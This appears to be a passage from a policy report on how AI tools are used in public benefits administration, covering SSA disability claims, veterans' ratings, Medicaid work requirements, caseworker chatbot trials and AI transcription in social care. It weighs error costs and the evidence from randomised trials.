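The planned summaries matter more to claimants. The Social Security Administration's *Limitation on Administrative Expenses* describes AI that will pick out the most important details of a case and link each one to the medical records, and it budgets $2.2 million for this in fiscal year 2027. The links are a sensible safeguard because an examiner can check a statement against its source in seconds, but they don't help with anything the summary omits. If a claimant's only psychiatric report is on page 640 and the summary leaves it out, no link will lead the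 examiner to it.

SSA also plans to use AI to help identify claims that have the evidence needed for a decision. If Carl's claim were wrongly flagged as ready, an examiner could deny it before his surgeon's report arrives.

At the hearing stage, the Social Security Administration's *FY 2027 President's Budget* includes $2.7 million for technology that supports the drafting of decisions. Its *Agency Strategic Plan FYs 2026–2030* (2026) lists "generating draft hearing dispositions" among the tasks the agency will automate. A judge will still sign each decision, but how carefully the judge can review the draft will depend partly on time. The agency wants its hearing operations to complete 121 cases per full-time year of staff work (2,080 hours) in 2027, up from 83 in 2025, which would cut the average from about 25 staff hours per case to 17. Some of that saving could come from better scheduling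 and less copying of documents, but a judge with less time also has more reason to accept a draft without changes.

Unlike the fast-track models, these tools can contribute to a refusal. Moving likely approvals up the queue gives nobody a reason to refuse a claim, but a summary can leave out evidence that would have won the case, and a draft can contain arguments for refusal. Controlled trials are needed to determine whether LLM assistance makes caseworkers more accurate.

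The evidence may also contain AI-written text. In April 2026, SSA sponsored a workshop on software that creates or edits medical records and on how the agency might identify and weigh information from such software (National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Medical Record* (2026)). An error in a doctor's automatically written note could pass into IMAGEN's summary and then into a draft decision. The three documents would then agree on the error only because they share a source.

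SSA is still working out how to govern its use of AI. A week after issuing the strategic plan, it published a *Request for Information (RFI)* (2026) seeking outside ideas on AI, including agentic AI, which can carry out multi-step tasks. The request covered how to choose projects, train staff and balance speed with accountability. The National Academy of Social Insurance's task force had already proposed some answers in 2025: people should stay in charge of disability decisions, AI should never be used to limit claimants' rights, and independent experts should evaluate the tools.

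On its web page *Super intelligence at Social Security*, the Social Security Administration now uses "super intelligence" for what it still calls artificial intelligence in the documents linked there. It says it has used the technology for more than 20 years, so the term covers ordinary predictive models as well as LLMs.

### Systems that can approve but not refuse

In one-sided automation, software can approve a claim or speed up its approval but can never refuse it. If the software does not identify a claim as a clear approval, an official considers it in the usual way.

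SSA's rules contained a version of this idea before any AI. The agency keeps a list of impairments so severe that an adult who has one, or something medically equal to it, qualifies without an assessment of what work they could do. If an adult's condition doesn't match, the examiner goes on to consider their past jobs and other possible work. SSA staff told the National Academies workshop that this was a "screen in" step and that nobody is refused for failing it. That is true for adults, but for children the comparison with the listings is the last step, so an examiner can refuse a child whose condition doesn't match.

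To compare the consequences of errors, suppose a hypothetical agency receives 10,000 claims. One system automatically approves the 1,000 strongest. Another approves the same 1,000 and also automatically refuses the 3,000 weakest.

| | Approves only | Approves and refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the software decides | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Wrong approvals | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong refusals | 0 | 150 |
| Claims left for officials | 9,000 | 6,000 |

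Suppose the benefit is $1,500 a month and the agency takes two years to discover each wrong approval. Each one then costs $36,000, and all 20 cost $720,000. If 50 of the 150 people wrongly refused appeal and win, the other 100 lose $36,000 each over the same period, or $3.6 million in total. The sum per person is the same, but the government can absorb the loss far more easily than someone who can't work. The agency can also find wrong approvals by reviewing the people it pays, whereas it loses track of people who give up after a refusal.

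This advantage shrinks if the agency later demands the money back. A claimant who answered every question honestly could then owe $36,000 because of a software error. The agency would have to waive such debts for the government to bear the cost of wrong approvals.

A serious argument for the two-sided system is that it leaves officials with a third fewer claims, so everyone else gets an answer sooner. Officials also make mistakes, and if they would have wrongly refused the same 150 people, the software has added no errors. An agency would need to test this before relying on it. Even with equal error rates, the software might concentrate its mistakes on people with one rare illness, while officials' mistakes would be more scattered.

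SSA's fast-track models have a more cautious design than either system in the table, because an examiner still makes the decision. A wrong flag moves a claim ahead in the queue but does not award a benefit.

### The people who wait longer

Moving some people to the front of a queue pushes the others back. Suppose an office receives and decides 100 claims a day and has 20,000 waiting, which means an average wait of 200 days. A model moves 10 of each day's claims to the front, and those people get an answer in 20 days. If the staff still decide 100 claims a day, the overall average cannot change, so the wait for the other 90 must satisfy:

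(10 × 20 + 90 × wait) ÷ 100 = 200

Ten people wait 180 days less, while the other ninety wait 20 days more, for a total of 220 days each. That may be fair when the ten are dying or have no other income, but the model selects for likely approval and available evidence, which are not the same as urgency.

The other claimants stop losing out only if the fast claims also take less work. If software approved all ten fast claims without an official, staff could use that time to cut the backlog by 10 claims a day, or 2,000 over 200 days. SSA's fast-track claims probably save some work, because examiners don't have to chase records. The saving disappears if the agency then employs fewer examiners.

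SSA had been using predictive models for years when waiting times rose sharply. Its inspector general found that the average processing time for a disability claim rose from 121 days in fiscal year 2019 to 219 in 2023, while the productivity of the state offices fell by 21 percent (NOSSCR's *SSA's OIG Releases Report on Staffing, Productivity, and Processing Times* (2025)). The fall in productivity coincided with the loss of disability examiners and other key staff. This shows that a fast track cannot make up for a shortage of examiners. It doesn't prove that the models failed, since waits might have been longer without them.

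People like Carl are the most likely to be passed over. The National Academy of Social Insurance notes that applicants may have little medical evidence because they are uninsured, live far from a clinic or have been homeless. It also warns that disabled people are often few in number, or not identified as disabled, in the data that developers use. Both problems make a strong claim look weak or unlike those in the model's training data. An examiner may come to treat the absence of a flag as a bad sign, although it means only that the software did not flag the claim as an easy approval.

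### Veterans' claims and British benefits

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) paid more than $195 billion in disability compensation to over 6.9 million veterans and family members in fiscal year 2025, according to ExecutiveGov. Its automated decision support software searches a veteran's records for relevant evidence, such as blood pressure readings, and assembles it for a claims processor. A VA employee then decides whether military service caused the condition and how severe it is.

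That second question makes one-sided automation harder here. VA rates disability in steps of 10 percent, and a higher rating pays more. A system that could only approve claims might still give a veteran 30 percent when the evidence supported 50. That would be a partial refusal, which a veteran pleased to have won might not notice. To be one-sided, the software would have to grant a rating that an official could raise but not lower, or leave the rating to staff. The home-care formulas in Arkansas and Australia raise the same problem because they set how much help people get.

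VA is exploring further automation of claims. ExecutiveGov reports that the GAO warned about the transparency and oversight of generative AI and urged VA to apply its framework for accountable use. VA has a mixed record of acting on GAO advice. The GAO (2026) told Congress that VA had fully implemented 28 of 43 recommendations made since 2021 on the disability compensation programme.

VA has offered little evidence that its use of AI is succeeding. Its budget documents stated that generative AI had saved employees two to three hours on average, but Government Executive (2026) could not tell over what period, so the gain could be substantial if weekly or trivial if yearly. VA also reported that all its high-impact uses of AI complied with federal risk management practices. Neither claim shows whether veterans receive more accurate ratings.

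The best-known AI at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is a machine-learning model that analyses requests for advances, which are loans to people awaiting their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. It flags requests that resemble past fraud, and an official reviews them before paying. The model can therefore delay a payment but not speed one up. An internal analysis from 2024 found differences in how it selected people by age, disability, nationality and relationship status. The official's review can prevent a wrongful refusal, but an honest applicant who is flagged still has to wait for the money.

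The department has also used AI to scan incoming letters for signs that a claimant may be at risk, so that staff can respond sooner. This is closer to SSA's fast track and has the same weakness, since a letter that describes a crisis in unusual words may not be flagged.

### Medicaid's work requirements

The 2025 reconciliation law will make automated searches for illness much more important. By 1 January 2027, states must introduce a work requirement for adults aged 19 to 64 covered by Medicaid's expansion to more people with low incomes. The federal health secretary can extend the deadline to the end of 2028 for a state making a good-faith effort to comply. People must generally show 80 hours a month of work, training or community service, or enrol in education at least half-time.

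People who are "medically frail" are exempt. The term covers, among others, people with a disabling mental disorder, a serious or complex medical condition, or a disability that significantly limits an everyday activity such as dressing. The law requires states, where possible, to use reliable information they already have, including Medicaid payment records, before asking anyone for proof. A state can search these records for diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital stays that point to serious illness, and can compare its list of members with other benefit records. This doesn't require an LLM, because officials can write a list of diagnosis codes and a simple program can exempt everyone whose records contain one.

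Carl now has Medicaid through the expansion while he waits for SSA to decide his disability claim. A pending claim doesn't exempt him. He joined recently, so there are few payment records to search, and his one visit to a doctor produced a code for back pain, which many people with full-time jobs also have. It is often hard to tell from a diagnosis code what a person can do.

If the state finds neither an exemption nor enough hours of work, it must send Carl a notice and give him 30 days to respond, during which he keeps his coverage. If he does not respond, or his evidence is not good enough, the state must check whether he qualifies for Medicaid in another way. If he does not qualify, the state ends his coverage, and he can ask for a fair hearing.

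The search itself can exempt Carl but cannot refuse him. That protection is much weaker than in SSA's fast track, where a person the software misses still gets a full review. Here, a person who is missed and does nothing loses health insurance.

Suppose 30,000 people in a state are too ill to work, and the state can identify 70 percent of them from its data. The other 9,000 must prove their illness. If two-thirds of them do so in time, 3,000 people lose coverage they should have kept under the law. The state could reduce that number to 1,000 by identifying 90 percent of the 30,000 from its data, or by helping eight-ninths of the 9,000 prove their illness in time. It could also use a broader list of diagnoses. That would exempt some people who could work, but the only harm would be that they keep their health insurance without reporting their hours.

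Arkansas used such a process when it introduced a Medicaid work requirement in 2018. It excused many members from reporting based on existing data, but still removed more than 18,000 people within months. A federal judge stopped the requirement in March 2019. Under the new law, states must also renew coverage for most expansion adults every six months instead of every year, which gives them more chances to miss the same person.

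Carl could try to meet the requirement by working. At $15 an hour, 80 hours a month would earn him $1,200, below the $1,690 at which SSA generally considers a person who is not blind able to support themselves by working. But an examiner could treat the job as evidence that he can do more. If he loses Medicaid instead, he will find it harder to see the doctors whose records he needs to win his disability claim.

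## Do language models help caseworkers get decisions right?

Someone waiting for a decision on a disability claim may never meet the examiner. They are more likely to meet a caseworker at a local nonprofit to ask about food aid, and the caseworker may put the question to an LLM. Researchers published randomised trials of two tools for caseworkers in March 2026. In Los Angeles, a chatbot's suggestions made caseworkers much more accurate on questions about food aid. In Colorado, staff who handled unemployment claims liked using an AI assistant but did no better with it on average.

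### What the tools do

The simplest tools look up rules. When a caseworker types a question, the software searches a collection of policy documents for relevant passages, and a language model writes an answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Nava, a company that builds software for public agencies, made a chatbot of this kind for caseworkers. According to Chen, Esposito and colleagues in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, it uses only sources that people have vetted and links to them. When a question falls outside those sources, it replies that it doesn't know. Retrieval makes invented rules less likely, but the search can still find a general rule and miss an exception on another page.

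In May 2026 the nonprofit Code for America and the AI company Anthropic announced a similar tool for SNAP, the US food aid programme. Their SNAP Policy Navigator connects Anthropic's Claude to federal regulations, parts of state manuals and official directives. A caseworker can ask how a change in a client's income affects benefits and get a plain-language answer with sources and suggested next steps. Jana Rhyu of Code for America said the user gets "clarity on policy, not a decision on overall eligibility" (Route Fifty's *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI* (2026)). In practice, though, an answer about policy can largely settle a question about a client's benefits, as it would if Carl's caseworker asked whether a 52-year-old with a pending disability claim can deduct his medical costs.

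There is no public evidence yet that the Navigator makes caseworkers more accurate. *Our Anthropic partnership* (Code for America, 2026) describes it as a first pilot and gives no results. Code for America also plans tools to review eligibility documents and draft letters to claimants.

Other tools fill in forms. Nava and the nonprofit Amplifi built an assistant that searches an organisation's databases and completes a benefit application while the caseworker talks to the client. It first scans the form and lists missing information. It then flags each field it has filled and explains where the data came from, and the caseworker corrects and approves the form. About a dozen staff at a children and families commission in Riverside County, California, have been testing it. They say it gives them more time to talk with clients, Route Fifty reports in *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for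 California caseworkers’ service delivery*. That is their impression, and it doesn't measure how often the forms contain errors. If the database still holds Carl's old warehouse wage, the assistant could copy it into a new application, and Carl would depend on a busy caseworker to notice.

Nava has also built software that checks the documents people upload. According to Civic Tech Chat's *Six Weeks to Launch*, Pennsylvania needed to catch bad uploads before they reached a caseworker, and Nava had six weeks to help. Colorado's tool drafts questions for claimants and employers. Some researchers use language models to turn written policy into program code, which an agency could run on every case.

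### The Los Angeles trial

For *LLMs in social services* (2026), Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues recruited 125 caseworkers through Los Angeles nonprofits between May and July 2025. They help people apply for benefits but don't decide claims. They had four years of experience on average, and people in their job may have to cover a dozen or more programmes. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP. The researchers asked them not to use Google, chatbots or other outside help.

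The team designed the questions to be hard. It used federal quality-control data to find the rules that agencies most often get wrong, had an LLM draft questions about them, and asked specialist auditors to revise the drafts. Two auditors had to confirm each answer. This produced a bank of 770 questions, of which the trial used 89.

One question is whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Only clients who are 60 or over or legally disabled can. Carl is 52, and he generally won't count as disabled under SNAP's rules until he starts to receive disability benefits. The correct answer for him is therefore no, but it will change if he wins his claim.

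The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to answer questions alone and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion with every question. They generated the suggestions in advance with GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, and set how many wrong ones each caseworker would see, from none to 21. This simulated ten chatbots of known accuracy, so the results remain useful as real chatbots improve.

| Chatbot | Caseworkers | Correct suggestions | Correct answers by caseworkers |
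|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | – | 49% |
| Low accuracy | 26 | 53–73% | 57.1% |
| Medium accuracy | 17 | 80–93% | 73.2% |
| High accuracy | 51 | 96–100% | 76.3% |

Random guessing would have scored 20 to 25 percent. Even the poor chatbots helped on average, because the caseworkers were wrong about half the time without them. The difference between the medium and high groups is only three points, and with 17 people in the medium group it could easily be chance. Caseworkers took about as long with the suggestions as without them, with a median of about 37 seconds per question compared with 38.

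The gain would probably be smaller at work, where a caseworker without a chatbot can still check the policy manual or ask a colleague. The researchers also chose the most helpful correct suggestion for each question, and participants didn't have to phrase their own queries. When the researchers tested Nava's real chatbot, it got 85 percent of the multiple-choice questions right, but only 76 percent of a set of 89 questions when it had to answer in its own words, which is closer to a real conversation. About 37 percent of participants failed an attention check, but excluding them gave similar results.

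### When the suggestion was wrong

To measure the effect of wrong suggestions, which the averages don't show separately, Gosciak and colleagues looked at the 35 questions for which some caseworkers had seen one. They graded each question's difficulty by how well the control group had done on it.

| Questions | No suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 29.7% | 85.4% |
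| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 22.2% | 79.1% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 13.2% | 67.7% |
| All 35 | 38% | 18.5% | 72.9% |

Wrong suggestions led many caseworkers to miss easy questions that most would have answered correctly without help. Average accuracy fell from 75 to 29.7 percent, a drop of 60 percent, though the researchers describe it as about two-thirds. The exact size matters little because it is based on only four questions. The researchers also chose the most plausible wrong suggestions, so a real chatbot's mistakes may sometimes be easier to spot.

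A chatbot can therefore do harm on questions that staff already handle well. On the easy ones, a correct suggestion added about 10 points and a wrong one took away 45, so a chatbot would need to be right about 81 percent of the time just to break even:

45.3 ÷ (45.3 + 10.4) = 0.81

On the hard questions, caseworkers working alone did no better than chance, so almost any informed advice would have helped them. Using the chatbot only when unsure makes sense if caseworkers can recognize when they are unsure. There was almost no correlation (0.04) between how accurate they thought the chatbot was and how accurate it was. More experienced caseworkers did not do much better on the test than less experienced ones.

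### When caseworkers ignored correct advice

Caseworkers' accuracy rose steadily with the chatbot's until the chatbot was right about 80 percent of the time. Above that level, their accuracy fell further and further behind the chatbot's. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". Caseworkers who saw only correct suggestions still got 35 percent of the hard questions wrong.

This probably happened because people's trust did not change with the chatbot's quality. Participants said they followed about 70 percent of the suggestions, and the researchers found no significant difference in how often people agreed with good and bad chatbots. Someone who rejects a fixed share of the advice regardless of its quality will reject more correct advice as the chatbot gets better.

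The figures for all 35 questions make it possible to estimate how many mistakes caseworkers would make on 1,000 similar questions. With a chatbot that is right 80 percent of the time, 800 suggestions are correct and 200 are wrong:

errors = 800 × (1 − 0.729) + 200 × (1 − 0.185) = 217 + 163 = 380

| Per 1,000 questions | No chatbot | 80% accurate | 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions | – | 200 | 50 |
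| Errors after a wrong suggestion | – | 163 | 41 |
| Errors despite a correct suggestion | – | 217 | 257 |
| All errors by caseworkers | 620 | 380 | 298 |
| Errors if they always followed the chatbot | – | 200 | 50 |

The better chatbot gives 150 fewer wrong suggestions, but caseworkers using it make only 82 fewer errors. When the chatbot is 95 percent accurate, about six in seven of their errors come after it has suggested the right answer. This count supports Gosciak and colleagues' conclusion that, as chatbots improve, failing to use correct advice will be a much larger problem than being misled by wrong advice.

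Caseworkers who reject good advice tend to make scattered mistakes, while a chatbot with the wrong rule on medical travel could mislead every caseworker who asks about it. But its developer can also correct the rule for everyone at once, if somebody notices the error.

The last row of the table shows that staff would have made far fewer mistakes on this test if they had always followed the chatbot, which is an argument for telling them to do so. Outside a test, though, nobody knows how accurate a chatbot will be on next month's questions, and staff who never disagree with it can't discover that it has become worse.

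The researchers would rather help people judge individual answers. They suggest quoting the policy word for word beside each answer, and are studying whether this improves accuracy. Nava's chatbot and the SNAP Policy Navigator already cite their sources, but the trial did not test citations. Warnings and confidence scores have had mixed results in earlier research, and a warning can make people distrust correct advice. The researchers also suggest that caseworkers might avoid chatbots for the most consequential questions, such as those about eligibility, but if those are also the hardest questions, caseworkers would lose the chatbot's help where it helps most.

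### Nava's 40 percent and its pilot

Nava describes the result as a 40 percent improvement. A reader could take this to mean that caseworkers went from 49 percent to 89 percent, which did not happen. Chen and colleagues are almost certainly expressing the trial's average gain of 21.4 percentage points as a share of the starting score:

21.4 ÷ 49 = 0.44, or 44 percent

The remaining difference may come from rounding or from how the groups were averaged. If the low, medium and high groups count equally, the gain is 19.8 points, which is 40 percent of 49. Neither version of the gain measures how much Nava's own chatbot helps its users, because both average over simulated chatbots, and more than half of the people who saw suggestions got them from a nearly perfect chatbot.

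Nava also tried the chatbot in real work. For 14 weeks, 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County could open it inside Benefit Navigator, a website run by Amplifi. About 65 percent of them used it, and they sent an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week. Use declined over time. According to Nava PBC, some caseworkers checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot it existed. Others preferred official websites, needed local information such as nearby shelters, or worried that its rules were out of date. Caseworkers asked for a "last updated" date on every answer.

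Forty percent of those surveyed would recommend the chatbot to colleagues. Its satisfaction score, the percentage of supporters minus the percentage of critics, was 11, so about 29 percent were critics. The chatbot's answers required a tenth- to twelfth-grade reading level, which is higher than the eighth-grade level usually recommended for the public, but they were easier to read than the policy manuals. The evidence on whether the chatbot made the work less taxing was inconclusive.

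Caseworkers who ask the chatbot only one question a week may still be using it well. If they open it only for unfamiliar rules, they are using it where the trial found the largest benefit. Nava's published findings from the pilot cover use, satisfaction, effort and readability, but not whether clients received the right benefits.

### The Colorado trial

Magesh and colleagues studied adjudicators in Colorado, who decide unemployment claims and so have more power over claimants. When the worker and the employer give different accounts, the adjudicator sends them questions, and weeks can pass before both have replied. Many adjudicators keep personal spreadsheets of questions to copy and adapt. A tool that wrote good questions quickly might save time and prevent a second round of questions.

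The agency required all claim data to stay inside its own secure system, so the team used a small version of Meta's Llama 3, an LLM that anyone can download and run. They trained it to draft questions using 46,000 examples from adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced. A larger model had first tidied the wording of these examples.

Eight adjudicators then worked through 200 old claims from people who had quit their jobs. Each adjudicator handled about ten claims a week, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. Because adjudicators vary so much, it mattered that this design let the researchers compare different people on the same claim and the same person under both conditions. The researchers collected 788 drafts.

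The tool saved an average of four seconds per claim, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It sped up some claims that were already quick, but on complicated ones adjudicators used the time saved for editing. They wrote to someone in 87 percent of claims with or without the tool, but with it they asked an average of 4.3 questions instead of 3.8. The added questions are a small burden on claimants unless they prevent another round of questions.

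Six reviewers from the agency's quality team and senior management compared pairs of drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

| Comparison | Result | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with AI against adjudicator alone | No clear difference | 750 |
| AI alone against the questions sent originally | AI preferred 54% to 31% | 90 |
| Adjudicator alone against the questions sent originally | Adjudicator preferred 56% to 26% | 105 |
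| Adjudicator with AI against AI alone | Adjudicator with AI strongly preferred | 202 |

### Why the tool beat past records but not the control group

The third comparison explains most of the puzzle. Even without AI, adjudicators in the trial wrote better questions than the agency had originally sent. They may have been more skilled than average, since the agency chose them. They had no backlog to clear, and the trial software put all the details of a claim on one screen. They also knew colleagues would review their work.

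Suppose reviewers had scored the drafts out of 100, and the old ones averaged 50. Drafts written during the trial might average 60 both with and without AI. An agency that compared only the new AI-assisted drafts with its old records would report a ten-point gain from AI, even though better working conditions produced the whole gain. Agencies often have only old records for comparison, and a vendor has little reason to suggest a control group. Magesh and colleagues noticed that vendors' demonstrations during the project were almost entirely about speed.

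An evaluation based on staff opinion would also have favoured the tool. All eight adjudicators called it very or somewhat useful, and six said they would use it regularly. Yet only half thought it saved time, and all eight said they had to edit its drafts. People can reasonably prefer editing a draft to starting with an empty page, even if it takes just as long and the results are equally good. In that case the tool benefits staff but not the person waiting for a decision.

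Magesh and colleagues believe the tool would probably improve quality in ordinary practice, especially when an agency has a backlog and many new staff. That is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The AI's lead over past records comes from 90 pairs and could be chance (p = 0.1). Magesh and colleagues also write that the AI performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator under ideal conditions, although their reviewers preferred the adjudicators' unaided work to the AI's.

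The researchers' most hopeful finding is that the tool may narrow the gap between adjudicators. Two participants said it often helped them find topics they would have missed. They asked 1.1 more questions on average with the tool, and reviewers strongly preferred their AI-assisted drafts. Their drafts were clearly weaker than their colleagues' without AI, but the difference disappeared when they used it. This could matter a great deal to claimants, whose results now depend partly on who handles their file. But the finding is based on only two people, and the researchers grouped participants by what they thought of the tool, not by experience. A trial with newly hired adjudicators would test the idea properly.

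The researchers found no sign that adjudicators trusted the AI too much or too little. Adjudicators used its drafts unchanged 22 percent of the time and discarded them almost entirely only 1 percent of the time, and their edits improved the drafts. These results look more encouraging than those from Los Angeles, but the Colorado team didn't plant any mistakes. It therefore didn't know which drafts left out something important and couldn't measure how often adjudicators would have missed the omission. The tasks also differ, because an adjudicator can improve a list of questions bit by bit, while a caseworker must accept or reject a confident statement of a rule.

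### Turning policy into code

An agency could use an LLM once to translate the rules into a program, have experts check the program, and then run it for everyone, rather than using an LLM on each case. The program would always give the same answer to the same facts. Experts have written such programs by hand for decades, but the work is slow and the rules keep changing.

Kennan, Garcia Guevara and Goodman, in *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, ran four experiments on SNAP and Medicaid rules between June 2024 and February 2025. They asked chatbots about policies, had LLMs summarise policies in a form software could use, and tried to generate working code. The models could help with the process but needed outside knowledge and human review for any policy with complex logic. The Beeck Center at Georgetown University, which published the work, says they did better with simple rules and detailed instructions.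 Web chatbots often risked giving wrong information confidently. One of the experiments used GPT-4o, and far stronger models have appeared since.

A reviewer can miss an error in the rule on medical travel. A correct program allows the deduction if the client is 60 or over *or* disabled. Suppose the LLM leaves out the second condition. A tester who tries a 59-year-old without a disability and a disabled 60-year-old will get the right answer both times. Only a test case with a disabled person under 60 reveals the mistake, and once the program is in use, every such person loses the deduction. A rule with ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 combinations. A computer can run them all in seconds, but someone has to know the right answers to check the results.

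Later research deals with this problem in different ways. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) checks generated rules against outside records of which South Korean companies legally count as small or medium-sized. It also cites a test in which nine LLMs strongly favoured the newer version of a law across 51,956 Chinese civil judgments. A model with that bias would be risky in an appeal over last year's benefits, because last year's rules usually apply. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) uses coded rules to check the agency. Its developers encoded California's food aid rules and designed software to compare them with the reasons the state gives claimants, using published appeal decisions as test cases.

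*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested eight LLMs on eligibility rules outside welfare. On the English-language requirement for British citizenship, the leading models tested got every case right, while the much smaller GPT-5-nano got 48.8 percent. An agency that picks a cheap model could therefore get very different results from those in a demonstration. The leading models' reported failures involve chains of exceptions, in which one exception modifies another. Benefit law is full of these. Dana's Medicaid claim in Tennessee, for instance, depended on an exception to the ordinary way of counting income.

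### What researchers have not tested

Neither trial involved a disability decision. Most questions about food aid have an answer in the rules, while a disability claim often depends on how someone weighs pain, fatigue and conflicting medical reports. The closest evidence comes from *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026), which gave descriptions of people to LLMs and to physicians and psychologists. The human experts granted a disability benefit slightly more often than the models. In both groups, ratings of how well a person functioned did not reliably match decisions on whether the person needed long-term help. The experts and models worked separately, so the study can't show whether an expert would decide better with a model's help.

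Long case files are another gap. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) describes one way to test how well an LLM reads them. Researchers working with a child welfare agency grouped its cases by length, from short to extremely long, and compared the progress an LLM identified in them with labels people had assigned by hand. A disability agency could test summaries of 1,000-page files in a similar way.

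Neither trial affected anyone's benefits, because the Los Angeles clients were hypothetical and the Colorado claims were already closed. To find out whether claimants are better off, researchers would have to follow live cases and measure wrong denials, decision times and successful appeals. Both trials used models from 2024. Newer ones should give fewer wrong suggestions, but the Los Angeles plateau suggests that staff would not make full use of the improvement.

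The trials provide even less evidence about AI agents that carry out several steps on their own, because a person approved every answer or draft. *HoosierHelp* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that help people find social services. It tests the software, not the staff who would rely on it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) is a simulation, and neither paper can replace a trial with working caseworkers.

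States are already adopting AI to reduce SNAP errors. Under the 2025 reconciliation law, most states that make errors in at least 6 percent of SNAP payments will have to pay 5, 10 or 15 percent of the cost of benefits, or $50 million to $150 million for every $1 billion in benefits. Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI that looks for problems in SNAP cases, as Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes states spending millions of dollars on untested systems. Advocates told Axios, in *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), that they saw little evidence of safeguards.

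The penalty also favors denying doubtful applications, because it is based on the payment error rate, which leaves out wrongful denials. If a tool flags Carl's application and a nervous official wrongly refuses it, Carl goes without food aid and the state's error rate does not rise.

Michigan, which had falsely accused thousands of people of fraud through MiDAS, uses a new AI tool to review SNAP payments before issuing them. The ACLU of Michigan learned of the tool from an official's testimony to state senators and requested the state's records on it in July 2026, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026).

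## What protects vulnerable people when AI listens, writes and answers?

British councils now use AI to write notes of social workers' conversations, and the US Social Security Administration uses it to answer calls, so a caller may reach an AI agent before a person. The caseworkers in Los Angeles could read a chatbot's suggestion before they acted on it, but people who need care may have no chance to check the AI's account of what they said in an assessment before it is used. An error at this stage can affect everything that follows, because the official or formula that decides the claim works from the record.

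### How a lost phrase becomes a smaller care package

A social worker using an AI transcription tool records a conversation. Speech recognition software transcribes it, and an LLM writes a summary or fills in a template. The social worker then checks the text and puts it in the person's file.

Pauline, an invented claimant, is 79 and lives in England. She has Parkinson's disease, which has made her voice quiet. She can wash herself on about two mornings a week, but on the others she can't stand at the sink for long enough. Her daughter has been helping but is about to move away. A social worker visits to assess Pauline's needs and puts a phone on the table to record her.

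| Stage | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Conversation | "I can wash myself on a good day, but mostly my daughter does it" |
| Transcript | "I can wash myself on a good day" |
| Summary | Pauline can wash herself |
| Care assessment | Washing: independent |
| Care plan | No help with washing |

Nobody can predict Pauline's bad mornings, so a care worker would have to come every day. At half an hour a visit and £25 an hour, the mistake costs her:

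0.5 hours × 7 days × £25 = £87.50 a week, or £4,550 a year

The speech software missed the end of the sentence, and the LLM left out "on a good day". A social worker who compares the summary with the transcript can catch the LLM's error but not the speech software's, because the words it missed are not in the transcript. Only someone who listens to the recording, or who was there and remembers what was said, can catch that one. If Pauline later complains, a reviewer will find a transcript, a summary and an assessment that all record her as able to wash herself. Where a formula sets the funding, as in Australian aged care, the answer "independent" also goes straight into the calculation.

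### What social workers told researchers

In February 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that researches the effects of AI on society, published *Scribe and Prejudice*, a study of AI transcription tools in 17 councils in England and Scotland. Its researchers carried out 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who used the tools. They also spoke to managers who bought or evaluated them and to outside experts. One of the researchers, Oliver Bruff, described the findings in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar run by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care. The tools have spread quickly. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, an article about the study, the institute's associate director reports that 85 councils used the same tool in 2025 (Parker, 2026).

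Almost everyone said the tools saved time, though the amount ranged from a few minutes to half the time they had spent writing documents. Some could finish work at a normal hour for the first time in years. Many said they listened better because they weren't taking notes. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services at Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, told the webinar that staff in a pilot had saved up to nine hours a week on average. He said that, unlike some other areas, the council would not use that time to give staff more cases.

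Even enthusiasts had seen errors. The most serious was a summary indicating that a client had suicidal thoughts. The social worker told the researchers that "at no point did the client actually, you know, talk about suicidal ideation", Social Work Today reports, and removed the passage before filing the record. Other summaries got names wrong, or described the weather and a family's pets when the important subject was the parents' arguments, which were distressing their child. One social worker called the way the tool referred to children "horrific" and spent a long time rewriting it.

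Councils make the social worker responsible for catching such errors, but the interviewees disagreed about what this involves. Some went through every line, which could take so long that they saved no time. Others skimmed the text for two minutes and pasted it into the council's system. Nobody thought their own records still contained AI errors, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' records. People can't report errors they missed, so what they noticed in colleagues' records is probably a better guide to whether errors get through.

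The study cannot show how often the tools make errors. The interviewees could describe only the errors they had noticed, and nobody compared their records with the recordings. If councils produced 100,000 AI-written notes a year, 1,000 would contain a dangerous fabrication at a rate of one in 100, and ten would at a rate of one in 10,000. A researcher could hear the story about suicidal thoughts at either rate. Councils' own evaluations provide little evidence about error rates because they mostly measure the time saved.

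Councils also disagree about when to use the tools. Some ban them from legally required assessments, decisions about mental capacity and work to protect people from abuse. Others allow them if the social worker checks the result and the person has agreed, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an English legal advice organisation. Some police forces forbid AI recording in joint meetings. A ban would prevent the error in Pauline's summary, but her social worker would rely on handwritten notes, which can also be incomplete. Parker accepts that AI-assisted records may be as good as an overstretched social worker's own notes, or better. To find out, researchers would have to check both kinds of record against the same recordings.

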